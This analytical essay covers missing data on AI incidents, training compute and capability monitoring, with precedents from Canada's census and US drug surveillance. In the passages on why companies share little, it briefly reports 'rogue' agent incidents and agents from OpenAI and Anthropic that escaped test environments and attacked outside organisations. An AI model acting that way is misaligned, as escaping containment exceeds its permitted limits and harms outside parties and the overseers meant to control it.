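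A program that backfills a gap should either mark each late entry and keep it out of the main trend, or run the same search on some months when monitoring was working normally. If the search finds half of the incidents the database recorded at the time in those months, the analyst can double the backfilled counts for the gap. Widely covered and obscure incidents need separate corrections because the search finds them at very different rates.

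### The two-source estimate

Two incomplete lists can reveal how many incidents both have missed. Suppose that one list has 120 incidents from a given year, another has 80, and 32 appear on both. The first list caught 32 of the second list's 80 incidents, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 120 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is

120 × 80 / 32 = 300

The two lists together contain 168 different incidents, so about 132 of the estimated 300 are on neither. The standard formula for small samples gives a total of 296, with a 95% range of about 230 to 360.

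Capture-recapture gets its name from ecology, where it is used to count fish and other animals. Health researchers use it to check disease registers, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites uses for tuberculosis in Portugal and for cases missing from a cancer registry. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to the behaviour of AI agents, using synthetic data, and sets out six conditions for its use there.

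The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose that 600 incidents happened, but the press covered only 300, and both lists draw on the press. If the first list includes 40% of the covered incidents, it has 120. If the second includes 27%, it has about 80, and about 32 are on both. These are the figures in the example, so the formula again gives 300, which is only the number of incidents the press covered. The lists would be the same if 3,000 incidents had happened and the press had covered the same 300.

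*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three of the main AI incident records: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. All three consist of incidents from publicly available news. Adding a third list normally lets statisticians estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other, but it can't detect incidents that are missing from all three. The AI Incident Tracker can't fill this gap because it classifies the entries of the AI Incident Database, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains.

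Other errors raise the estimate by shrinking the overlap between the lists. This happens if editors of one list deliberately leave out incidents already on the other, or if two entries are not recognised as the same event, which is a danger with composite stories. In the example, missing 8 of the 32 matches would raise the estimate from 300 to 400.

The method needs a source that does not depend on the press. The mandatory reports are the obvious candidate, but California will publish only anonymised totals, which outsiders can't match with other records. The Office of Emergency Services could do the matching itself and publish only the share of its reviewed incidents that also appear in the AI Incident Database. That would show the database's reporting rate for the gravest incidents without identifying any company, but the rate would not apply to scams or fake images.

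Two incident lists can help to repair a trend even if they are dependent, because the repair needs only the change in the reporting rate. Suppose the first list is interrupted while the second continues as before. Before the interruption, the first list includes 32 of 80 incidents on the second, and afterwards it includes 16 of 80, so its coverage has halved relative to the second's. If the first list recorded 20 incidents a month before the interruption and 15 after it, doubling the 15 to 30 recovers the true growth of 50%. With lists this short, the halving is uncertain, and the real change could be anything from a fall of about a tenth to a rise to 2.5 times the earlier rate. The correction also fails if the press cuts its coverage of AI, since both lists would shrink.

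### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor says companies stay silent because of liability and governments because of politics. He points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found against Meta and Google, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

Events since McGregor wrote in June only partly fit his account. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, and four more in October. These mostly resembled security breaches more than harm to customers, and McGregor expects security incidents to be easier to share. Harm to users tends to become public in other ways. Many AI Incident Database entries about chatbots and suicide or violence begin with an allegation, often in a lawsuit. Lawsuits may therefore discourage companies from disclosing incidents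 while also adding to the public record, so their net effect on the reporting rate is unclear.

His account also leaves out the incidents that companies don't know about. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Neither legal protection nor California's deadline, which runs from the day the developer finds out, would have helped during the months before discovery. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had counted at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most with no known real-world harm. Even if only one in a hundred was serious, the disclosed cases were a small sample chosen by the companies.

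McGregor makes a stronger case about governments. He notes that California and the EU collect reports of only the most serious cases. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where sharing is already routine, and to label the data as such. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June, would define the kinds of incident and prepare a path to federal reporting, beginning with voluntary steps. Starting with security incidents is probably the quickest way to begin an official record, but its coverage would be thin, since only 11 of the 148 entries in Atherton's summary fall under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

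He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would not learn how many incidents there were.

He would like AI to have a blameless reporting culture like aviation's, but an entry in the OECD's monitor on 4 December shows how far off that is. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after both reported that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. The Commission has good reason to investigate, but other companies may conclude that it is safer not to report such incidents.

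Blameless reporting would not produce a usable trend by itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which runs American aviation's voluntary reporting system, says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend. People's willingness to report changes over time. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern about voluntary data from AI companies, because the companies with the best relations with government may supply the most.

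Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend mandatory reporting for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reporting for everything else, since broad or vague duties discourage reporters or leave the agency with too much poor data. The mandatory class matters most for measuring a trend because its definition can stay fixed for years and inspectors can check the reports against company logs, which would give a direct estimate of the reporting rate.

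## Gaps in records of computing power

Some incidents are never written down, but a training run on thousands of chips is better documented because the developer pays for every hour of it and keeps logs. The developer therefore usually has a figure for training compute, even when it has not released one. Outsiders fill these gaps in the public record with estimates.

Risk assessors want to know how much compute a model's training takes because models trained with more compute tend to be better, as Epoch AI notes, and because a developer can forecast the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. Lawmakers have also used training compute to set thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, as did a US executive order of October 2023.

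### Estimating a figure from outside

Analysts usually multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. They fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at around 30 to 50% for large runs.

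Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation for 90 days of 86,400 seconds, the total is

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 operations

An outsider would know none of these inputs exactly. The number of chips might come from a news report about a data centre, and the duration from a remark in an interview.

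| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The highest total is seven times the lowest. All the totals are above the EU's threshold, but some are below 10^26 and others above it, so an outsider could not be sure whether California's law covers the model.

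The extremes overstate the doubt because they require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total narrows to between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25, and the chance that the run passed 10^26 is about 3%. In practice the errors are often related. For example, an analyst who has the wrong data centre in mind will get the number of chips, their speed and perhaps the duration wrong.

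Peak speed, an input to estimates of computing power, depends on how the chips store numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and when a developer doesn't say which it used, Epoch AI often has to guess. Reported compute also depends on what counts as an operation. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, and a US rule proposed in 2024 counted this as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same run.

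Analysts have few known values to guide their guesses. One Epoch AI analysis had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and another had durations for 38 leading language models. The second found that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so an analyst who reuses last year's duration will underestimate this year's by nearly 30%.

For some models even these guesses are impossible. To list the models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold, then tried to estimate their compute. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it makes the compute record depend on the capability record. Using the list as evidence that compute predicts capability would therefore be partly circular.

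### From OpenAI's chart to Epoch AI's database

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, a chart of the largest training runs since 2012. They found that the compute used in these runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. They could estimate the compute because researchers at the time usually published their hardware and training times, or enough about the model to count its operations.

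Epoch AI, which started in 2022, continued the work with a much larger database. It now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, compute doubles in a little over five months. Joining this trend to OpenAI's shows a sharp slowdown, partly because the two cover different models. OpenAI's chart followed a few record-setting systems, including the Go program AlphaGo Zero, while Epoch AI's estimate covers leading language models. Kearns selected different models from Epoch AI's database and got a doubling time of a little over four months.

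Since 2023 the series has depended much more on estimates. OpenAI withheld the figure for the computing power used to train GPT-4, and two months later Google gave none for PaLM 2. Meta published one for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 in 2024, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Exact figures now come disproportionately from developers of open-weight models.

Figures for training costs are no easier to find. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to model hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff costs because there was so little public data. They estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. This estimate is a weak check on the compute series, because chips are among the largest costs and a wrong guess about the number of chips distorts both.

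Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If fivefold yearly growth continued, some developer had passed 2 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026. Outsiders would probably have only indirect evidence of it.

### The American reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was meant to give the government the figures that developers had stopped publishing. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, allows the government to compel companies to provide information. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing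 clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes this survey as a pilot. That September, the Bureau proposed a rule to make the survey regular. The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to report every quarter, including anything they planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The Bureau expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies and estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work.

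After its first report, a company would have had to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to add before it could stop filing. This would have made the record unusually good, because the Bureau could have distinguished a quarter without large training runs from a missing report, which outsiders usually can't do.

The Bureau could also have used the cluster reports to check the training figures. The reporting threshold for clusters was a peak of 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in 33 days. If a company with several such clusters had reported no large training runs, the Bureau would have had reason to ask what the clusters were being used for.

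The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the revocation halted both the rulemaking and the companies' duty to submit safety tests. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

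The government collected only one round of answers, when, by the Bureau's account, virtually every model in use fell below the threshold. The answers may show something about companies' plans, but one round can't show a rate of growth. The law keeps them confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and the Bureau doesn't appear to have published even a total. If the files have survived, a future survey could start from them.

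### What developers report now

| Rule | Threshold | Who can get the figure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10^26 | Commerce Department | Nothing so far |
| US federal rules since | None | Whoever a developer chooses to tell | Whatever the developer publishes |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | No routine recipient | Safety documents without a compute figure |
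| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission | A list of models with systemic risk |

The order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June 2026 did not change the federal position. It doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The EU has the strongest claim to the figures. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also record the compute and training time for each general-purpose model and provide the record on request. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept any estimation method accurate to within 30%, which is much narrower than the sevenfold range in outsiders' estimates. These duties began in August 2025, and models already on the market by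 then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could therefore fill in part of the record for 2023 to 2025, but the Act doesn't require it to publish the figures. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't cover compute.

### Canada's voluntary census

Public disclosure of compute now works like a voluntary survey with few respondents. When Canada made a compulsory survey voluntary, the data suffered, and Canada could measure the damage better than most countries could have.

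Until 2006, one Canadian household in five had to complete a long census form about subjects such as education, work and housing. In 2010 the government decided to make these questions voluntary, and the head of Statistics Canada, Munir Sheikh, resigned over it. The agency sent the new National Household Survey to one household in three to make up for the refusals. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute that opposed the change, put the extra cost at $22 million. More households answered than in 2006, but the response rate fell from about 94% to 68.6%.

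Nield and Nordstrom (2016), in *Response Bias in Voluntary Surveys*, compared the survey with the three previous censuses and concluded that it under-represented high earners and young people and over-represented women and married people. The evidence on women is weak, since their share differed from that of 2006 by only a tenth of a percentage point. The share of married adults rose from 48 to 59%, a suspiciously large jump for five years, though some of it may come from how the data files classify unmarried couples who live together. The finding on high earners is more worrying because they are few, and losing them distorts measures of inequality.

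Statistics Canada could check for bias more directly because the short census form was still compulsory, so the agency knew the names, ages and sexes of people who had ignored the voluntary survey. Staff looked these people up in the 2006 census and compared their old answers with those of people who had responded (Post 2013, *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey*). For most countries of birth the bias was small, but the survey overestimated the number of people born in the Philippines by about 8%. The comparison could not include people who were born or immigrated after 2006.

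The worst losses were local. Statistics Canada's studies showed that estimates became too biased to use when non-response, counting both missing households and unanswered questions, reached 50%. According to its *Data dissemination for NHS standard products*, the agency withheld standard results for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities for this reason, including 43% of those in Saskatchewan. Most of the 1,128 were small and many were rural, so together they held only 3.4% of the population. The problem would hardly have shown in a national total, but these municipalities had no standard results on subjects such as their own housing.

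A new government restored the compulsory form in time for 2016, and the response rate rose to 96.9%. Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Census of Population, 2016* treats the risk of bias as similar to that of 2006, so users can compare those two years with reasonable confidence. It warns users making comparisons with 2011 to allow for the different response rates, especially in small places. Restoring the compulsory form also didn't recover the data for municipalities missing from the 2011 results. It did avoid a problem Post had pointed out, that a second voluntary survey in 2016 would have had no recent compulsory one to check it against.

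The developers that stopped reporting their computing power are mostly those with the largest AI models, so a trend fitted only to published figures would be too low at the frontier. The public also has no compulsory survey it can use to measure this bias. The 2024 American survey might have helped, at least for the companies it covered, but its answers are confidential.

### What late disclosure can repair

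A developer that kept its logs can publish the compute figure for a 2023 model in 2030 with no loss of accuracy, whereas testing the model itself that late would require the old software and settings. Companies do sometimes release such records, as OpenAI did with four years of pretraining loss. A late figure also helps analysts estimate compute for models whose figures remain undisclosed. If the true total in the worked example turned out to be 8.1 × 10^25, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.5, and the analyst would have reason to recheck estimates for other models trained on the same kind of cluster.

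Such figures matter more to the public record for some questions than for others. At fivefold growth a year, the highest total in the worked example is about seven months of growth above the central one. An error that large at the end of a five-year record would only change the estimated growth from 5-fold a year to about 4.1-fold or 6-fold. Estimates are good enough for the long trend, but not for deciding whether a particular model falls under a law. The regulator needs that answer when the model is released, and it is of little use years later.

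Figures released late can also be hard to compare because developers may count computing power differently. One might count only pretraining, while another includes reinforcement learning, failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Combining their figures would introduce an offset of unknown size, even if each figure were exact. Requiring developers to publish after a fixed period, such as two years, would stop them from choosing which old figures to release, while protecting most of the commercial secret.

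### Whether training compute still tracks risk

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although, by Epoch AI's estimate, it very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied it to a smaller model. An analyst who had used training compute to fill a gap in capability results for 2025 would therefore have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably use more again.

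Final training runs also use only a small part of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and it found that other companies also spent most of this money elsewhere, for example on experiments. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, which makes this gap harder to fill than the one in training compute.

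Training compute doesn't measure the capacity to run finished models. That capacity limits how many AI agents can work at once, which matters for some of the gravest risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or AI that speeds up its own development. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, and that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

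Spending is one way to track a company's total computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But spending depends on price as well as quantity, so a cheaper generation of chips would look like a slowdown.

Training compute remains useful for deciding in advance which models to test, because a very large run is expensive and hard to hide from chip and electricity suppliers. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less selective each year. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. It expects its counts to miss more models as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models attract less attention and their developers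 publish less about them.

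## Decisions made while data are missing

A gap in a record does harm when somebody would have decided differently with the missing data. To test for this, an analyst has to name a decision, the person who makes it, and the result that would have changed that person's mind. For some data series, nobody can name such a result. Others are already so close to it that they could reach it unnoticed during a gap of a few months.

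### Detection delay

Suppose an AI developer has promised stronger safeguards once its models pass a certain level of capability. An outside program tests the best model every month and publishes the result a month later. The capability can pass the threshold at any moment between two tests. On average this happens half a month before the next test, so the public learns of it 1.5 months late. This lateness is the detection delay, and its average is

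delay = (time between tests) / 2 + time to publication

If the program closes for 12 months, the average wait for a test rises to 6 months and the delay to 7.

Meanwhile the capability keeps growing, by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it has reached about 1.3 times the threshold when a monthly program reports the crossing, and 3.8 times when the report comes after a year's gap. It can reach 12 times the threshold if the crossing happened just after the program closed, because the report is then 13 months late.

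An assessment of a new model can realistically take a month to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release (CAISI, 2026).

### Safety thresholds, releases and cyber defence

Developers can test their own models to learn whether they have passed a safety threshold, without waiting for outside programs, but outsiders need the public record to check the developers. When a model may already have passed a threshold, as METR judged of Anthropic's mid-July models, even a delay of 1.5 months can make an outside check come too late to matter.

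A test can influence a release only if it is finished before the release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its parameters downloadable by 27 July. The British and American institutes had at most 11 days to report on the model before anyone could run it. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covered only hacking and found the model significantly less capable at it than the newest closed models.

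The people who defend computer systems have the clearest deadline. They have to fix weaknesses in those systems before an open-weight model matches a hacking capability that first appeared in a closed model. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking in June as Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February, which gave defenders about four months. With monthly tests, they would have had an average of two and a half months left after hearing of the capability. During a year's gap in testing, they would hear of it after seven months on average, which is longer than the four months they had.

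Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a UK AI Security Institute study of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. The institute found that the gap varied by test and was smaller on narrow hacking tasks. It warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare.

### How far Chinese models trail

American officials also use capability results to judge the country's lead over China. The US limits sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, partly to keep Chinese developers behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists the size of the lead and what it means for export controls among the questions policymakers must answer. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition.

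Evaluators usually measure in months how far a new Chinese model lags American ones. They find the American model that it roughly equals and count the time between the two releases. CAISI reported the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the lag for GLM-5.2 is calculated from the release dates.

| Chinese model | Who judged it | Roughly equal to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, evaluated April 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
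| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

CAISI (2026) traces the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro to the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was roughly level with the best American ones. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On CAISI's private software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a puzzle test whose questions few outsiders had seen, they scored 46% and 79%. In mathematics, where every model did well, there was almost no difference.

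The estimated lag between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier depends far more on the choice of tests than on statistical error. Changing the tests moved the estimate by six months. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If the American frontier climbed those 460 points in eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month, so the margin of error amounts to about half a month.

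The lag may have shrunk from eight months to six during the spring, but the figures in the table are not strictly comparable because CAISI's list of tests changed slightly between the two reports. The lag also gets shorter when American progress speeds up, even if Chinese models come no closer in ability. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, a Chinese model 460 points behind would trail by four months instead of eight.

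If CAISI had been closed in April, officials would have had DeepSeek's figure of two months and whatever private groups published. It is harder to say whether this would have changed export policy. A short lag could persuade one official to drop the controls because they have failed, and another to tighten them. The harm from a gap in this series is hard to establish until officials decide how they would respond to a given lag.

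GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in that comparison, so a year's gap in monitoring would also have left officials unsure how capable the leading American model was.

### American drug monitoring before fentanyl

The United States let two drug-monitoring programs lapse shortly before its worst drug epidemic, and researchers have since identified what the country could no longer measure.

The Drug Use Forecasting program interviewed people in jail soon after their arrest and asked for a urine sample. It began in 1987 in 23 places, according to the National Institute of Justice, which replaced it in 1998 with a better-designed version, the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring program (ADAM). ADAM collected data in about 35 places until 2003, when the Justice Department's funding ended. *Giving Drug Policy Decisionmakers the Data They Need* (Pardo and Kilmer, 2022) puts its cost at about $10 million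 a year. The White House drug policy office revived it in 2007 with enough money for ten counties, cut it to five in 2012, and ended it after 2013. The final report, *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report* (Hunt, Chapman and colleagues, 2014), attributes the closure to budget restrictions.

The other program, the Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN), collected data on drug-related visits to hospital emergency departments through 2011. SAMHSA, the federal agency that ran DAWN, planned to get the same information from a new national hospital survey, according to its *About Emergency Department Data*. The agency later revived DAWN, but stopped collecting data again in June 2025.

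Illicit fentanyl, an opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, began to spread in late 2013. *Deaths Involving Fentanyl, Fentanyl Analogs, and U-47700* (O'Donnell, Halpin and colleagues, 2017) reports that deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from 3,105 in 2013 to about 20,000 in 2016.

The worst loss was the estimate of how many people use heroin heavily. Heavy users rarely turn up in household surveys, but many of them get arrested. The federal household survey suggested that about 200,000 people used heroin daily or nearly so in 2016. Pardo and Kilmer compared this with an estimate of 1.6 million by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which relied heavily on ADAM. A government that plans treatment places from the lower figure would provide for only one in eight of the users in the RAND estimate.

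RAND had to extrapolate from the last ADAM results to produce its figures for 2014 to 2016. Midgette, Davenport and colleagues (2019) wrote in *What America's Users Spend on Illegal Drugs, 2006–2016* that they were not confident about using this method again. They also found no way to estimate fentanyl use from ADAM data. Deaths could not be used to estimate it either, because deaths per kilogram change as naloxone, the antidote, becomes more common, and because fentanyl is probably more likely to kill a cocaine user than a heroin user with a tolerance for opioids.

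Three years later, researchers could offer only an upper limit. Kilmer, Pardo and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How Much Illegally Manufactured Fentanyl Could the U.S. Be Consuming?* that an accurate estimate was impossible, but thought it unlikely that Americans had consumed ten tons or more of pure fentanyl in 2021.

The household survey did not ask about illicit fentanyl until 2022. It then found that 0.2% of people aged 12 and over had used it in the past year, half the figure for heroin, although other data showed heroin declining and fentanyl rising, according to *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys*. RAND's *Use of Illicit Opioids in the United States Is Much Higher* (2025) reports a figure of 7.5% from an online survey of 1,515 adults in June 2024. The online figure may well be too high, since careless answers inflate estimates of rare behaviours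 in such surveys. A range of 0.2% to 7.5% is little help in planning treatment.

Gaps in monitoring had already weakened the data on methamphetamine. Midgette and colleagues point out that the first version of ADAM ended just as use of the drug was thought to be near a peak, between 2004 and 2006. The second version covered few counties where the drug was common, and it closed as other signs of use began to rise again. In Sacramento, one of the few such counties it covered, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine rose from 31% in 2000 to 51% in 2013, when the testing stopped.

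### What other data showed about fentanyl

The precedent is weaker evidence that interrupting monitoring causes a warning to be missed. Hunt and colleagues list the ten drugs in ADAM's urine test, which do not include fentanyl, so the test would probably have missed it. The program could have added fentanyl, as it had added oxycodone in 2007, but the five counties left in 2013 were in Georgia, Illinois, Colorado, New York and California. CDC's *Increases in Fentanyl Drug Confiscations and Fentanyl-related Overdose Fatalities* (2015) names the ten states where police made over 80% of fentanyl seizures in 2014, and none of these five is among them.

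DAWN would have had a better chance. *The abuse potential of kratom according the 8 factors*, a review of a different drug, remarks that DAWN's hospital data had quickly revealed earlier fentanyl outbreaks, even small local ones.

Other sources did provide a warning. Medical examiners in Rhode Island recorded twice the usual number of overdose deaths from November 2013 to March 2014, many of them involving fentanyl. *Increase in Fentanyl-Related Overdose Deaths* (Mercado-Crespo, Sumner and colleagues, 2014) reported the finding that June. Crime laboratories reported 945 fentanyl seizures in 2013 and 4,585 in 2014. In Ohio, fentanyl-related deaths rose from 92 to 514 over the same period. The death counts were too low because many coroners didn't test for fentanyl without a specific reason, but the increase was clear.

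The Drug Enforcement Administration issued a national alert in March 2015. In October 2015, 16 months after the Rhode Island report, the CDC advised coroners to test for fentanyl and doctors to expect to need more naloxone. Much of the delay in the national warning therefore came after the data had arrived, and an uninterrupted ADAM would have done little to shorten it. The loss of ADAM did, however, do real damage to treatment planning.

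Midgette and Reuter (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets*, give a reason to doubt that even a prompt warning would have saved many lives. Overdose deaths had doubled about every eight years for four decades, with no visible response to changes in policy, and on their chart fentanyl looks like a continuation of that trend. This is a serious objection, but steady growth doesn't prove that policy had no effect, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it. The trend has also broken since. Brookings' *The cost of chaos* reports that deaths fell between 2023 and 2024, enough to meet a federal 2025 target about a year early.

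### The case for letting a series end

Keeping an old data series going uses money and staff time that could go toward a better one. The National Institute of Justice faced this choice in the 1990s with Drug Use Forecasting. The program had ten years of results, but its interviewers had questioned whichever arrestees were easy to reach, so the results did not represent any definable population. The institute replaced it with the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring program (ADAM), which used proper sampling. ADAM's published trends start only in 2000, but researchers who later relied on them were better off than they would have been with a longer run of bad data.

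AI tests become uninformative faster. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, was once the standard measure of language models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that the top score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. It is hard to think of a decision that suffered because of this. By the spring of 2026, METR's time horizons were also becoming uninformative. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

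Fewer, better tests can also give an earlier warning. Suppose a program raises the alarm only when a result exceeds the threshold by two standard errors, to avoid false alarms. With monthly tests, a scatter of half a doubling and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alarm comes on average about 3.3 months after the crossing, before any publication delay. With quarterly tests and half the scatter, it comes equally soon and takes a third as many rounds of testing. The program benefits only if it can afford the better tests. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Halving the scatter by adding tasks alone could take four times as many tasks.

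Sometimes another program does similar monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. If METR closed for a year, anyone following the institute's results would still know that AI was improving quickly.

A monitoring result doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. According to IFP, the federal government had more than a year of warning that AI models were nearing the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. When Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 gained that ability, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. A gap in the capability record during that year would have made little difference to the government, because it had made little use of the record.

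### When a gap is affordable

These arguments are good, but they apply only to some programs. A useful first check is how far the latest result is from the nearest threshold. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so if the latest result is a tenth of the critical level, the capability would reach that level in about a year. If progress doubles its pace during the closure, the capability would get there in six months. To close safely for a year despite such a speedup, a program would need a latest result of about a hundredth of the critical level, and few AI series with a threshold have that much room.

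Staff can check whether a test is saturated before they close it. If its results can no longer show which side of the threshold a model is on, stopping the test loses nothing for that decision. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it could have shown that the model had passed a threshold of 2 hours, but not whether it had passed one of 20 hours. The program still needs a measurement, however, so dropping a saturated test without replacing it leaves a gap.

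Whether an overlapping series can replace an interrupted one depends on whether it would show the same threshold crossing to the same people in time. British results could replace METR's for someone who wants to know the general direction of progress, but a developer could not use them to determine whether a model had passed a threshold stated in hours of human work. A planned replacement can't fill the gap until it produces results. The hospital survey meant to succeed DAWN was still under development when fentanyl arrived, and Brookings says that nothing has meaningfully replaced ADAM.

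The claim that nobody uses a data series deserves the most suspicion, because researchers may find uses for it later. ADAM interviewers asked arrestees what they had paid for drugs, and Pardo and Kilmer explain that researchers later needed those answers to estimate how much money trafficking organisations were earning. If money is short, it can still be reasonable to let a program that looks unused lapse, but its staff should first ask outside researchers whether they need the data.

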